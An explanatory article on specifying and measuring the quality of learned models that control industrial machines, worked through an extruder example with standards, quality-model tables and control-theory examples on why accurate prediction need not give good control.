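# Quality models for learned models in industrial control: how far a model can be trusted to drive automatic machine behaviour

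## What does it mean for a learned model to drive a machine?

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of machines and processes such as furnaces, distillation columns and production lines. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, speeds and flows, a controller compares the measurements with target values, and actuators such as heaters, valves and motors make the correction. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote by hand the rule that links measurement to correction. Factories now also use learned models, which engineers fit to data. Some predict what the process will do, and others, called policies, choose actions based on sensor readings.

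Trust in a learned model that drives a machine can rest on three separate claims, which people often confuse: that the model predicts well, that the process runs well, and that nobody gets hurt. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, report on all three for polymer lines in car-parts plants that use software from their employer, Liveline Technologies. The predictions of their process models have an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured outputs. An index of how comfortably the process stays within its specification limits is 10 to 25% higher under the learned policy than under a tuned conventional controller. The company attributes no safety incidents to the learned models since 2023. These are the company's own figures, and even if they are accurate, none of them implies the next. The safety record,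 for example, may be due more to the conventional controller that can take over than to the models. A quality model, the structured list of properties by which engineers specify, measure and judge a product, has to keep the three claims separate, which is easier to do for a particular machine.

### An extruder, from sensor to screw

An extruder melts plastic and forces it through a shaped opening, the die, to make pipe, film or sheet. Pellets drop from a hopper into a heated barrel, where a rotating screw carries them forward, melts them and pumps out the melt. According to *Single Screw Extrusion Control* (Abeykoon, 2016), the aim is a well-mixed melt at a uniform temperature and pressure. Most extruders instead control the speed of the screw and the temperature of the barrel.

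The barrel has several zones, each with its own heating and cooling. A University of Rhode Island project brief describes one such zone. A thermocouple (an electrical temperature sensor) sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. The PLC switches the electric heater through a relay and opens a valve when the zone needs cooling. An operator can see the temperature on a screen and change the setpoint, the value the controller tries to hold. The screw has a separate loop: a sensor measures its speed and a variable-speed drive adjusts the motor. The screw's speed determines how much plastic comes out, as the extruder maker Davis-Standard (2021) explains.

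Both arrangements use feedback, meaning the controller acts, measures the result and acts again. Engineers call this closed-loop operation because the controller's output changes the process, which in turn determines the controller's next input. A forecasting error in closed loop therefore alters the plastic and the data for the next decision, whereas a similar error in a forecast that is only displayed on a screen changes neither.

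Accurate feedback doesn't help much if it measures the wrong quantity. SPE Extrusion Division's *Extruder controls* (2019) points out that when a controller holds a zone within one degree Fahrenheit of its setpoint, only the spot where the thermocouple sits is under good control. Abeykoon adds that thermocouples in the barrel wall mostly register the temperature of the metal and miss rapid changes in the melt. Melting depends mainly on the screw's design and the polymer's properties, not on the heaters, according to Plastics Technology's *The Role Barrel Temperatures Play in Melting*. The control loops also interfere with one another, since a faster screw heats the melt by friction. Every zone can therefore be at its setpoint while the product comes out wrong, which is a large part of the appeal of a model that predicts the melt itself.

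### PID, prediction and trial and error

The usual controller for a barrel zone is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give its ideal form as

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds + Kd·de(t)/dt

where u is the control signal (here, how much heat to apply) and e is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The three gains Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers that an engineer tunes.

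The proportional term responds to the present error, so a zone 20 degrees too cold gets twice the correction of a zone 10 degrees too cold. Used alone, it usually stops short of the target. In one of Åström and Murray's worked examples, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change undone, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The integral term removes the remaining error by adding up past error, so that the correction keeps growing until the error is gone. If the heater is already fully on, as in a cold start, the sum keeps growing with no effect, and the zone then overshoots while the sum falls back. FBSwiki's *PID Control* describes this as integral windup. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, in effect extending its current trend in a straight line. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals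 and paper, which found PID in 97% of the regulatory ones.

Unlike PID control, model predictive control uses a model of the process. At each step, the controller predicts how the process would respond to various sequences of future moves, picks the sequence that minimizes its objective function within the limits, makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Abeykoon describes a 2012 extruder trial in which, judged by product diameter, predictive control of melt pressure and barrel temperatures outperformed commercial PID controllers. If the controller's model is learned, its prediction errors affect the machine's moves.

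Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, adjusting it in whatever direction raises a numerical reward. Trials on a real extruder would waste plastic and perhaps wreck a barrel, so they usually run in a simulation. Gu and colleagues first fit a process model that takes 120 time steps of signals such as barrel temperatures and screw speed and predicts the next 30 steps of outputs such as melt temperature and part dimensions. This serves as a digital twin, a simulation of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with its data. They then train the policy against the twin. At each step every output contributes

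−α·(ŷ − y\*)² − β·[ŷ outside its limits]

to the reward, where ŷ is the output, y\* its target, and the bracket equals 1 outside the specification limits and 0 inside. Process experts set the weights α and β for each product. The hat on ŷ matters a good deal, because it marks a prediction: the training rewards good plastic in the twin, and no real plastic enters the formula.

### How much authority the model has

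The most modest job for a learned model is to estimate something that no instrument measures. Engineers call such an estimator a soft sensor. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes one that runs a process model alongside the real reactor to calculate the reaction's speed and the heat it releases. That soft sensor uses physical equations, but a learned model can do the same job, and Abeykoon proposes a soft sensor for the temperature profile across an extruder's melt. An estimate on a display can do little harm by itself. But if a PID loop uses the estimate as a measurement and it is 10 degrees too low, the loop turns up the heat, so the estimator has most of a controller's authority over the process.

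The next case is a model that advises an operator. When the manufacturer REHAU extrudes edge bands, operators regulate the pressure through eight adjustable parameters whose effects are highly non-linear. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) argues for a learned model that predicts the pressure and also explains its predictions, since a person has to decide whether to follow them. How much protection this decision gives depends on the operator, and one who accepts every suggestion adds little except delay.

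A model with more authority chooses setpoints within limits and leaves the PID loops to reach them. This fits how plants already work. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems as layered, with higher controllers handing setpoints to PID controllers below. The policies in Gu and colleagues' system work this way. If a policy produces a setpoint outside its range, a simpler, trusted PID controller takes over as the fallback controller. These limits are a basic form of runtime guard, a component that checks, limits or replaces the model's output before it reaches the machine. Limits on individual setpoints can miss bad combinations, such as a low barrel temperature with a high screw speed, even though each may be permissible separately.

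A model can also drive the actuators directly. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of control systems, announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt its reinforcement-learning algorithm at a chemical plant, after the algorithm had controlled a distillation column there for almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. The operators first spent six months reviewing the model's recommendations and entering the acceptable ones by hand. The model then ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product, and it has been in routine use for over four years. On an extruder, the equivalent would be a policy that switches the heater relays and sets the motor speed with no PID loop in between. Direct control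 by a learned model is no longer exotic. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its main plant control system that supports "AI control" and includes "AI estimation", on sale since 19 November.

The greatest authority a model can have is to reconfigure the machine, which means changing its parameters, software, equipment or task rather than controlling it within a fixed arrangement. On the extruder, that might mean new PID gains, a rewritten PLC program or a switch to another product. Reconfiguration ranks above direct control because it can remove the limits that confine a model in any of the lesser roles. The nearest commercial example is an AI agent that Siemens extended to the process industries in November 2026. It checks existing control logic and builds new control modules, but it does this for engineers working on a plant project rather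 than letting a production line reconfigure itself.

### Control functions and safety functions

All of these roles belong to ordinary control, which is meant to make good product. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Davis-Standard fits an emergency stop to every system, primarily to protect operators, and builds it either as a hardwired circuit with safety-rated relays or with a safety-rated PLC. If the stop circuit is independent of the temperature and speed control, a learned model can ruin a day's production without making the stop less effective.

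A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a graded limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. It applies to the whole function, from the sensor or button through the logic to the contactor that cuts the power. If somebody presses the emergency stop and the screw keeps turning, that is a dangerous failure. A SIL does not limit how often the stop trips for no reason, although such trips cost money. Higher levels require dangerous failures to be rarer, and the numerical bands matter when someone tries to prove that a model meets them.

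Some safeguards mainly protect the machine. Davis-Standard (2021) reports that extruders commonly have two pressure alarms. One warns the operators, and the other, at a higher pressure, shuts the extruder down before the equipment is damaged.

Suppose a policy raises the screw speed when the filter ahead of the die is half clogged, and the pressure climbs. If an operator responds to the warning, the plant loses some off-size product. If nobody does and the shutdown works, it loses more product and some hours of running time. If someone has disconnected the pressure sensor, the barrel or the die may fail, and hot plastic and metal may hit a worker standing in front of it. The model's output is the same in each case, but the severity of the outcome depends on the rest of the installation, so an accuracy score cannot measure how dangerous a model is.

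The model still affects safety when the machine has independent protection. A policy that drives the pressure to the shutdown limit every week gives the shutdown about fifty times as many chances to fail as one that does so once a year. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The column kept its alarms, its interlocks (automatic blocks on hazardous actions) and rule-based limits on the model, and operators could switch the model off.

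### Four ways to go wrong

A learned model may have to run in conditions it was not trained on. If a policy was trained on new polymer and the plant loads a batch with recycled content, which melts to a thinner liquid, the policy still issues a setpoint that looks like any other. Gu and colleagues note that viscosity, filler and moisture vary between suppliers, so a change of material lot can shift the process abruptly. Training on a wider range of conditions helps up to a point. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) studied a controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, and found that it was robust within the range of conditions simulated in training and less precise outside it. For a plant, the equivalent boundary is the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers have tested and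 approved the model.

Drift is a change in the process or its inputs that makes past data a poorer guide to the present. As an extruder's screw and barrel wear, the same speed pumps less melt, so readings that once went with good product now go with thin product. Gu and colleagues retrain about 3.2 times per product per quarter, and 68% of those cycles follow changes to equipment or process. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026), which covers work at CERN's Proton Synchrotron, a particle accelerator, calls this upkeep a general drawback of learned methods and suggests that a simpler controller might be preferable. A model retrained on a worn extruder may predict bad product very accurately without being able to prevent it because, as the SPE Extrusion Division warns, even elaborate controls usually cannot correct for a worn screw.

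A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator used to train it. Every simulator is somewhat wrong, and usually the policy just performs below its best on the real process. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that case with further training on real process data. Exploitation is worse because the errors that affect the policy are no longer random. Training searches for actions that earn a high reward, so it tends to find flaws that make bad actions look good. Suppose the extruder's twin has hardly any data on a cool barrel with a fast screw and wrongly predicts perfect dimensions there. The policy may settle on that combination because it scores well in simulation, then send half-melted pellets into the die on the real line.

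The last failure is acting on out-of-date information. If the link to a PLC drops and the software keeps supplying the last barrel temperature, 185 degrees against a target of 200, a policy may keep raising the heater setpoint while the reading stays the same. Some delay exists even when every link works. According to Plastics Technology's *How to Collect & Interpret Process Data in Extrusion*, feedback on an extruder's pressure can correct only changes that last ten minutes or more, because the loop is too slow for shorter ones. Old data is a problem for conventional controllers too, and a range check will not catch it in either case, because 185 degrees is an ordinary barrel temperature. The software has to check when the measurement was made.

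## What is a quality model, and what does it measure in a learned controller?

One entry in a quality model would be a rule that rejects any setpoint based on a temperature more than five seconds old. It comes under the characteristic performance efficiency and its sub-characteristic time behaviour. The measure is the time from the sensor's reading to the resulting setpoint's arrival at the PLC, and the threshold is five seconds. The entry also has to name the thing measured, which here is the whole installation, because timing the model on a developer's computer would leave out the network link, where much of the delay may arise.

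Other entries concern the data, the learned model by itself, or the system in use. On an extruder, a plastic grade missing from the training records is a fault in the data, and a poor forecast of melt temperature is a fault in the model. A pressure peak comes from the system, which combines the model, the PID loops and the machine. Scrap in an ordinary month depends on the system in use, which includes operators who switch the policy off when they distrust it.

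### The international standards

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC 25010, a general quality model for software and computer systems. The current edition (ISO, 2023) has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. It covers only the product, and related standards cover data, quality in use and quality measures.

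Safety is new in this edition. Its sub-characteristics include operational constraint (keeping within safe limits), fail safe and hazard warning, all of which apply to an extruder. But the term is broader here than it is in a plant. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a community site about software quality, defines safety as avoiding harm to "people, business, software, property or the environment". A ruined batch and a burned hand could both count, so plant staff who want to know whether anyone will get hurt have to separate injury from the other harms themselves.

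ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general model to AI. The first edition dates from June 2023, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged in August 2024 (ISO, 2024). The first edition came out a few months before the revised ISO/IEC 25010, so its product model has no safety characteristic. A second edition will add one. The draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), was open for voting until March 2026, and arc42 listed a final draft in September. CEN's catalogue lists the European version for publication in July 2027. A contract that cites ISO/IEC 25059 should therefore give the edition's year.

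The draft adds six sub-characteristics to the general product model: functional adaptability, environmental sustainability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability. It also revises the note on functional correctness, which now states that machine-learning systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". This change is sensible, and it means somebody has to decide how much incorrectness is acceptable.

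Some of the new definitions are easier to test than others. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in early enough to prevent harm, and on an extruder one can time that with a stopwatch. Robustness is the ability to stay correct "under any circumstances", which no finite set of trials could establish. Functional adaptability is the ability to learn from new data or from earlier actions. CEN warns that it has no simple scale from bad to good, because a system that learns from its own choices can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. For example, a policy that adapts to a week of contaminated pellets may overcorrect when clean ones arrive. Demanding a minimum amount of adaptability would therefore make little sense, but the plant could measure how much scrap the policy makes after each change of material.

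The definitions come without numbers. Measures for them are in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, which ISO is also revising.

### Building a quality model for one use

Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, describe how to get from such a list to something a team can test. They worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, and at Fujitsu. Their method has six steps, which a team repeats as it learns more:

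1. Fix the structure: every property belongs to a particular thing, has at least one measure, and has a rule for judging the result.
2. Describe the use and its context, including how critical the system is.
3. Go through the stages of a machine-learning project, from the business goal to daily operation, and note what each stage requires.
4. List the things that affect quality, under five views: model, data, system, infrastructure and environment.
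5. Draw up a table of candidate properties and measures for those things.
6. Select the ones that matter for this use and set targets.

The industrial case comes from Fujitsu's accounting centre, where a learned model sorts purchase order requests into three categories, a job people used to do. A monitoring system and a set of expert rules catch wrong classifications, and the team retrains the model when there are too many. The method should also work in a plant, but some of the measures won't, because sorting orders involves no closed loop. For instance, accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor test of a controller, even though it is a fair test of a model that sorts orders.

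The method is useful because it makes its users decide on trade-offs before they have a favourite model. In one example, two models fill in missing values in the data. The rules require an average relative error of at most 5% and almost no variation between runs. The first model passes, with an error of 5% and a standard deviation of 0. The second is more accurate, with an error of 3%, but fails because its standard deviation is 0.2.

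The 5% limit also shows why thresholds rarely transfer. At a melt temperature of 200 °C, a 5% error is 10 degrees, which could be enough to spoil the product. In kelvins, the same error is only about 2% but has the same effect on the plastic, so a temperature threshold should be set in degrees rather than as a percentage.

There is little evidence that the approach helps. Fujitsu asked six people, most of them developers, about the properties and measures. They already knew and used 77% of the 22 properties and were using 45% of the 34 measures. Technical difficulty or cost had kept them from using another 15% of the measures. So practitioners recognise the list, but their answers don't show whether it leads to better systems. Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their process still lacks a comprehensive evaluation.

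### Properties of the model and properties of the system

A plant often buys a policy from a supplier who has never run the plant's extruder and so can't test everything in ISO/IEC 25059. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main complaint, arguing that the standard mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the learned component. Its example is co-existence, the ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. A developer who has only the component can't test that, but the plant can turn it into a requirement that the developer can test. For example, the plant can require that the policy use at most 30% of the computer's processor time, so that the alarm software keeps running.

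Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, began with 163 quality attributes from three ISO standards and two published studies. They merged duplicates into 80 groups, then asked whether one could test each group on the component, whether it was a system property that placed requirements on the component, or whether one could test it only on the system. Some groups fitted more than one description. The 44 that they judged testable on the component became 35 defined attributes and, after more merging, 30 attributes in seven categories:

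| Category | Examples of its attributes |
|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | Monitorability, testability |
| Confidence | Functional correctness, explainability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Robustness, reliability, time behavior |
| Maintenance and evolution | Retrainability, replaceability |
| Responsible AI | Fairness, health and safety risk consideration |
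| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

The raters initially showed moderate agreement on where to draw the line between component and system, about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They resolved their disagreements by discussion.

One attribute they dropped was trustworthiness, because they considered it a composite of others, such as reliability and robustness. Once a team has measured all of those, it has nothing further to test. This seems right, and it means that a buyer's specification for a "trustworthy" policy is too vague to test until it names those attributes.

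It is less clear that Lewis and colleagues should have kept "health and safety risk consideration", which they define as the component's capability to mitigate the risk its results pose to users' health and safety. That risk depends largely on the rest of the installation, so by their own criterion most of this attribute belongs to the system. The supplier can test only narrower properties, for example that the policy never requests a speed above a stated limit. Lewis and colleagues also leave data quality to a separate model that they have yet to build, which is a large omission for a plant whose records may cover only a few materials.

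To check the result, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025, asking among other things which properties people test. Accuracy and related properties made up 24 of the 128 answers. Inference quality came second with 8, while robustness had 5 and drift had 2. Lewis and colleagues take this as confirmation that testing concentrates on prediction.

The numbers only modestly support that conclusion. Accuracy was the most common answer, but four in five answers named something else. The question asked what people test "or should" test, so the replies mix what people do with what they think they should do. The 24 mentions came from 22 people, so at least one person contributed more than one, which is easy when accuracy, recall and F1 (a combined score for classifiers) are in the same group.

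Respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness most important, and replaceability was in the bottom five. But a plant that retrains its models as often as Gu and colleagues do needs to know that each new version can replace the old one. All 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes catches more problems before production, but this was their opinion of a favourably worded statement, and nobody counted the problems. More than half had previously done no more than read about quality attributes.

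### Schemes closer to the plant

Neither quality model specifies how much evidence is enough, although a learned model with more authority over the machine needs more. The voluntary *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), addresses this by grading. It separates the external qualities that a product should achieve from the internal qualities that developers manage to achieve them. The five external qualities are safety or risk avoidance, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. The nine internal qualities are problem analysis; data design; the data's coverage, uniformity and adequacy; the model's correctness and stability; the reliability of the underlying software; and the maintenance of quality in operation.

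In this grading, a team first identifies what the learned component is responsible for and sets the levels of safety, performance and other external qualities it must reach. From these the team works out a level for each internal quality, and each level has its own requirements. A higher demand for safety thus becomes, for example, a demand for better coverage in the data, which a developer can act on. A plain list of attributes lacks this link. The 2023 text is the third edition and the latest in English, though AIST published a fourth in Japanese in December 2023.

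Japan also has a guideline specifically for plants, which the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) compiled in November 2020 with the labour and economy ministries to help assess the reliability of AI that plant operators introduce. FDMA's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021) announces a revised version with added explanations. A plant owner's comment, which FDMA published in English, shows why the guideline was needed. The owner said that nobody had sufficiently assessed the AI's reliability, so they would trust it only with non-critical facilities, which might not need maintenance in the first place. An AI vendor complained that it was hard to get plant owners to understand the reliability of its product. Learned models tend to be most useful in the facilities where their failure would be most serious, so a plant that avoids all risk also gives up most of the benefit.

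Both guidelines cover learned models in general. *Quality Management for AI-Generated Self-Adaptive Resource Controllers* (2025), an article in the journal *Machines*, concentrates on controllers, especially those that reinforcement learning produces. It proposes five metrics (performance, robustness, explainability, fairness and sustainability) and a further layer, called responsible AI, for weighing them against one another. Fairness has a technical meaning here: a policy should not favour one action over another unless the favoured action has the higher expected long-term reward. Performance is also a matter of reward, including how much of it the controller loses early in training and how long it takes to recover. Robustness is a ratio:

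robustness = performance with disturbances / performance without them

The closer the ratio is to 1, the more robust the controller. The article lists five disturbance patterns for the test: random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse and two kinds of repeating wave. These would suit an extruder well, since a new batch of pellets resembles a step and a momentary sensor fault resembles an impulse.

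The ratio can mislead, though. A controller that scores 50 with or without disturbances gets a perfect 1, while one that falls from 100 to 80 gets 0.8, despite being better in both conditions. The reward that Gu and colleagues use consists only of penalties, so it is never above zero, and the ratio can rise as performance under disturbances gets worse. If disturbances double the penalty from −10 to −20, the ratio is 2, and the policy meets a requirement of "at least 0.8". The plant would do better to measure the wall thickness of the disturbed product in millimetres. The article's worked case is a controller that allocates computing resources in a cloud, and its catalogue is still mostly conceptual, so it's a source of ideas for a plant rather than a tested standard.

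### A worked example for the extruder

The following quality model is for a policy that sets barrel temperatures and screw speed on a line that makes plastic pipe. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real plant would have to derive its own.

| Thing measured | Property | Measure | Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Coverage | Hours of records for each permitted pairing of plastic grade and screw-speed band | At least 20 in every pairing | Inventory of the records, with sensor calibration dates |
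| Process model | Functional correctness | Error in melt temperature predicted five minutes ahead | Within 2 °C for 95% of predictions in every grade | Production runs recorded after the training data |
| Policy | Robustness | Rise in wall-thickness error when a melt sensor reads 3 °C too high | At most 10% | Simulated sensor faults, with a few repeated on the machine |
| System | Time behaviour | Age of the temperature reading when the resulting setpoint reaches the PLC | At most 5 seconds, or the PLC rejects the setpoint | Time-stamped logs from the plant network, including a test with the link cut |
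| System | Functional suitability | Share of pipe length within the wall-thickness tolerance | At least 99.5%, and no lower than under PID control | Trial runs that alternate the policy and PID control on the same batches |
| System | Operational constraint | Highest melt pressure, as a share of the shutdown pressure | At most 90%, without exception | Pressure logs from trials, and simulated runs with a clogged filter |
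| System | Intervenability | Time from the operator's command until PID control takes over | At most 1 second in every test | Switch-overs during start-up, steady running and a change of grade |
| System in use | Resource utilization | Electricity per kilogram of saleable pipe | No higher than under PID control | Meter readings over three months of ordinary production |

A good threshold is based on the product's tolerance. Suppose the wall may be 0.1 mm too thick or too thin, and each degree of melt temperature changes it by 0.02 mm. If the plant allows prediction error to use up 40% of that tolerance, the model's temperature predictions may be off by 2 °C, which corresponds to 0.04 mm. The limit applies in every grade because a pooled figure can hide errors in a small group. If a grade makes up 3% of production, the model could miss the limit on every prediction for that grade and still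 be within 2 °C for 95% of all predictions.

The last column matters as much as the threshold. Process data change slowly, so one minute on an extruder looks much like the next. If a developer shuffles the records and tests on a random tenth of them, nearly every test record closely resembles one in the training data, and the measured error is smaller than it will be next month. Testing on later production runs avoids this. Siebert and colleagues list the independence of training and test data as a separate property.

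Only the process model row measures whether the model predicts well. The rows on product within tolerance and electricity per kilogram measure whether the process runs well. Meeting the pressure and switch-over requirements would make dangerous situations rarer or shorter, but it would not establish that nobody gets hurt. Preventing injuries also depends on the emergency stop and the pressure shutdown, which are covered by functional safety standards.

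### One overall score

Eight results are hard to compare, and a manager choosing between two policies may well prefer one number. Siebert and colleagues let a team weight each property by importance and add the results into a single index, which they describe as common practice for presenting software quality to managers. Gu and colleagues also use a composite score to judge retrained models.

The problem with adding scores is that a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. For example, suppose three properties are each scored from 0 to 100, with weights of 0.4 for product quality, 0.4 for efficiency and 0.2 for pressure, and a pass mark of 75. The pressure score is 100 if the peak stays within 90% of the shutdown pressure, and drops by 10 for each percentage point above that. Policy A stays within the 90% limit. Policy B makes better pipe with much less energy, but its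 pressure peaks at 97%.

Policy A: 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 80.0

Policy B: 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 98 + 0.2 × 30 = 81.2

Policy B passes and beats policy A. The breach cost it 14 points, and it earned 15.2 back, most of them from efficiency.

Giving pressure more weight can work for one limit, but not for the dozens a plant may have. For a pressure score of 30 to make an otherwise perfect policy fail, the weight w must satisfy 100(1 − w) + 30w < 75, so w must exceed about 0.36. With three such limits, the weights would add up to more than 1. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them (a weighted geometric mean) penalises low values more and puts policy B just below the pass mark. But policy B would have passed with 79 if its pressure had peaked at 96%, which is still well over the limit.

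The better reply for someone who wants to keep the score is to set a minimum for each property that matters and reject any policy that falls below any of them. This rules out Policy B whatever the weights, and the score only ranks the remaining policies. I think this answers the objection. Once every candidate respects the pressure limit, letting lower energy use make up for slightly more scrap is an ordinary business decision.

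Minimum thresholds have weaknesses. They protect only the properties someone listed, and only as those properties were measured, so a limit on average pressure would miss a short peak. A limit of 90% also accepts 89.9% and rejects 90.1%, even though the sensor may not be able to tell them apart. If the sensor can be wrong by one percentage point, the plant should require a reading of at most 89%. A long list of strict minimums may also rule out every policy. It is then tempting to relax whichever threshold the preferred policy missed, which brings back the trade-off that the thresholds were meant to prevent, but without a calculation that shows it.

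## Does a more accurate model give better control?

The quality model for the pipe line limits the process model's error in melt temperature to 2 °C and sets separate limits for the pipe. Prediction error is much easier to measure than pipe quality because it requires only recorded data. A more accurate model often leads to better pipe, but the exceptions can be large, and they occur even with simple equations and no learning.

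### Two pairs of plants

Åström and Murray compare two plants, as control engineers call the processes they control:

P₁ = 100/(s + 1)  and  P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

These are transfer functions, a shorthand for differential equations in which multiplying by s means taking the rate of change. The first stands for dy/dt = −y + 100u, where u is the input and y the output. If u rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, y climbs towards 100 and gets 63% of the way there in one second. The second plant has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, as if the heater and the sensor were both slightly slow. On a plot of several seconds, the two curves look almost the same. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial that reproduces the example, adds noise to the simulated measurements and notes that the noise would make it very hard to tell which model fits better.

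Under unit feedback, the input is the setpoint minus the output, u = r − y. The first plant then obeys dy/dt = −101y + 100r, and a deviation shrinks by 63% in about a hundredth of a second. The second plant has two lags of 0.025 seconds, each longer than that, so the correction is still acting after the error has gone and pushes the output past the target.

Some algebra shows whether these overshoots die out. A small disturbance evolves as a sum of terms of the form e^(st), where s takes the values that solve 1 + P(s) = 0. The disturbance fades only if all those values have negative real parts. For P₁ the only solution is s = −101, so the loop is stable. For P₂ the equation becomes

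0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0

When all the coefficients of a cubic are positive, the loop is stable exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion). Here the middle product is 0.0532 and the outer product is 0.0631, so the loop is unstable. The output oscillates about seven times a second, and each swing is about 23% larger than the last, until an actuator reaches its limit or something breaks.

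By the same criterion, the loop becomes stable if the gain is reduced from 100 to below about 84. JuliaControl multiplies the feedback by 0.2 and gets a well-damped response. A model that omits the two lags is therefore good enough for a low-gain controller but not for a high-gain one, although its prediction error is the same in both cases.

The reverse case pairs P₁ with P₃ = 100/(s − 1), which stands for dy/dt = +y + 100u. With the input held at 1, the first plant approaches 100, while the second passes 600 after two seconds and keeps growing. No forecaster would confuse them. Under unit feedback, however, they obey

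dy/dt = −101y + 100r  and  dy/dt = −99y + 100r

The two systems settle at 0.99 and 1.01 times the setpoint, at almost the same speed, because the feedback adds −100y to both equations, and this term is much larger than the difference between them. They behave alike only while the loop is closed. If the sensor fails, or an operator takes over and holds the input fixed, P₃ diverges.

The Vinnicombe metric compares how plants would behave under feedback, on a scale from 0 (alike) to 1. Åström and Murray give 0.98 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, though their formula yields 0.89 for the first, the figure that JuliaControl reports. Both figures for the first pair are far above the limit of one third that Vinnicombe recommended. The metric gives most weight to behaviour around the crossover frequency, where the loop goes from amplifying a signal to weakening it. Åström and Murray write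 that, for many processes, a model has to be fairly accurate only around that frequency. An average error over plant records weights the frequencies quite differently, because most of the records show slow and steady running.

### Objective mismatch

Training a learned model usually minimises its average error over recorded data, but a controller's performance depends on the model's errors in the states the controller will visit, and those states depend on the controller. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it in simulation, training 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged figure run. Models that predicted data from expert runs more accurately tended to give higher reward, but there was no clear trend between reward and accuracy on data from the whole range of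 states.

Lambert and colleagues adjusted the last layer of one pole-balancing model, about 1% of its parameters, to make control worse without making prediction worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to the validation data improved slightly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee good control. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers had to search for this one.

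An optimiser makes a model's errors matter more because it tends to choose settings for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, just as a policy exploits errors in its simulator. Suppose 100 combinations of barrel temperature and screw speed would all give 2% scrap, and the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 1% scrap on average. The optimiser picks that combination, but the plant still produces 2% scrap. Although the model is unbiased across the 100 combinations, its prediction for the chosen one is too low by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

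A model that predicts more accurately can give worse control. In *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used model predictive control to make a drone tilt a beam and roll a ball to a target. They corrected a physical model of the ball in two ways, with a general neural network and with a structured formula for friction and the beam's shape. Over 60 time steps of recorded motion, the error in predicted position was about 3.9 cm with the network and 5.0 cm with the formula. On the real rig, the steady error was 19.4 cm with the network, 1.8 cm with the formula and 3.6 cm with the uncorrected physical model.

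The likely reason is that a predictive controller uses the model to compare commands, so the model must correctly predict the effect of each command. In one test, the network predicted that a small command would move the ball slightly the wrong way by the end of the controller's half-second horizon. Liu and colleagues do not call this a complete explanation. Still, a model can match recorded motion closely and get the effect of a command wrong, because the commands in a recording have already been chosen.

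A model trained on ordinary plant records can easily make this mistake. Suppose a PID loop raises the heating whenever cold pellets arrive, and the melt stays at 200 °C. In the records, heating varies and melt temperature doesn't, so a model may learn that heating has no effect. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, found a similar problem in simulated homes with heat pumps. They gave Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, 21 days of data from routine operation. It forecast room temperature accurately, but its forecast hardly changed when they raised or lowered the planned heating by 6 degrees. It responded much better when given a history in which the heating had varied independently of conditions in the room.

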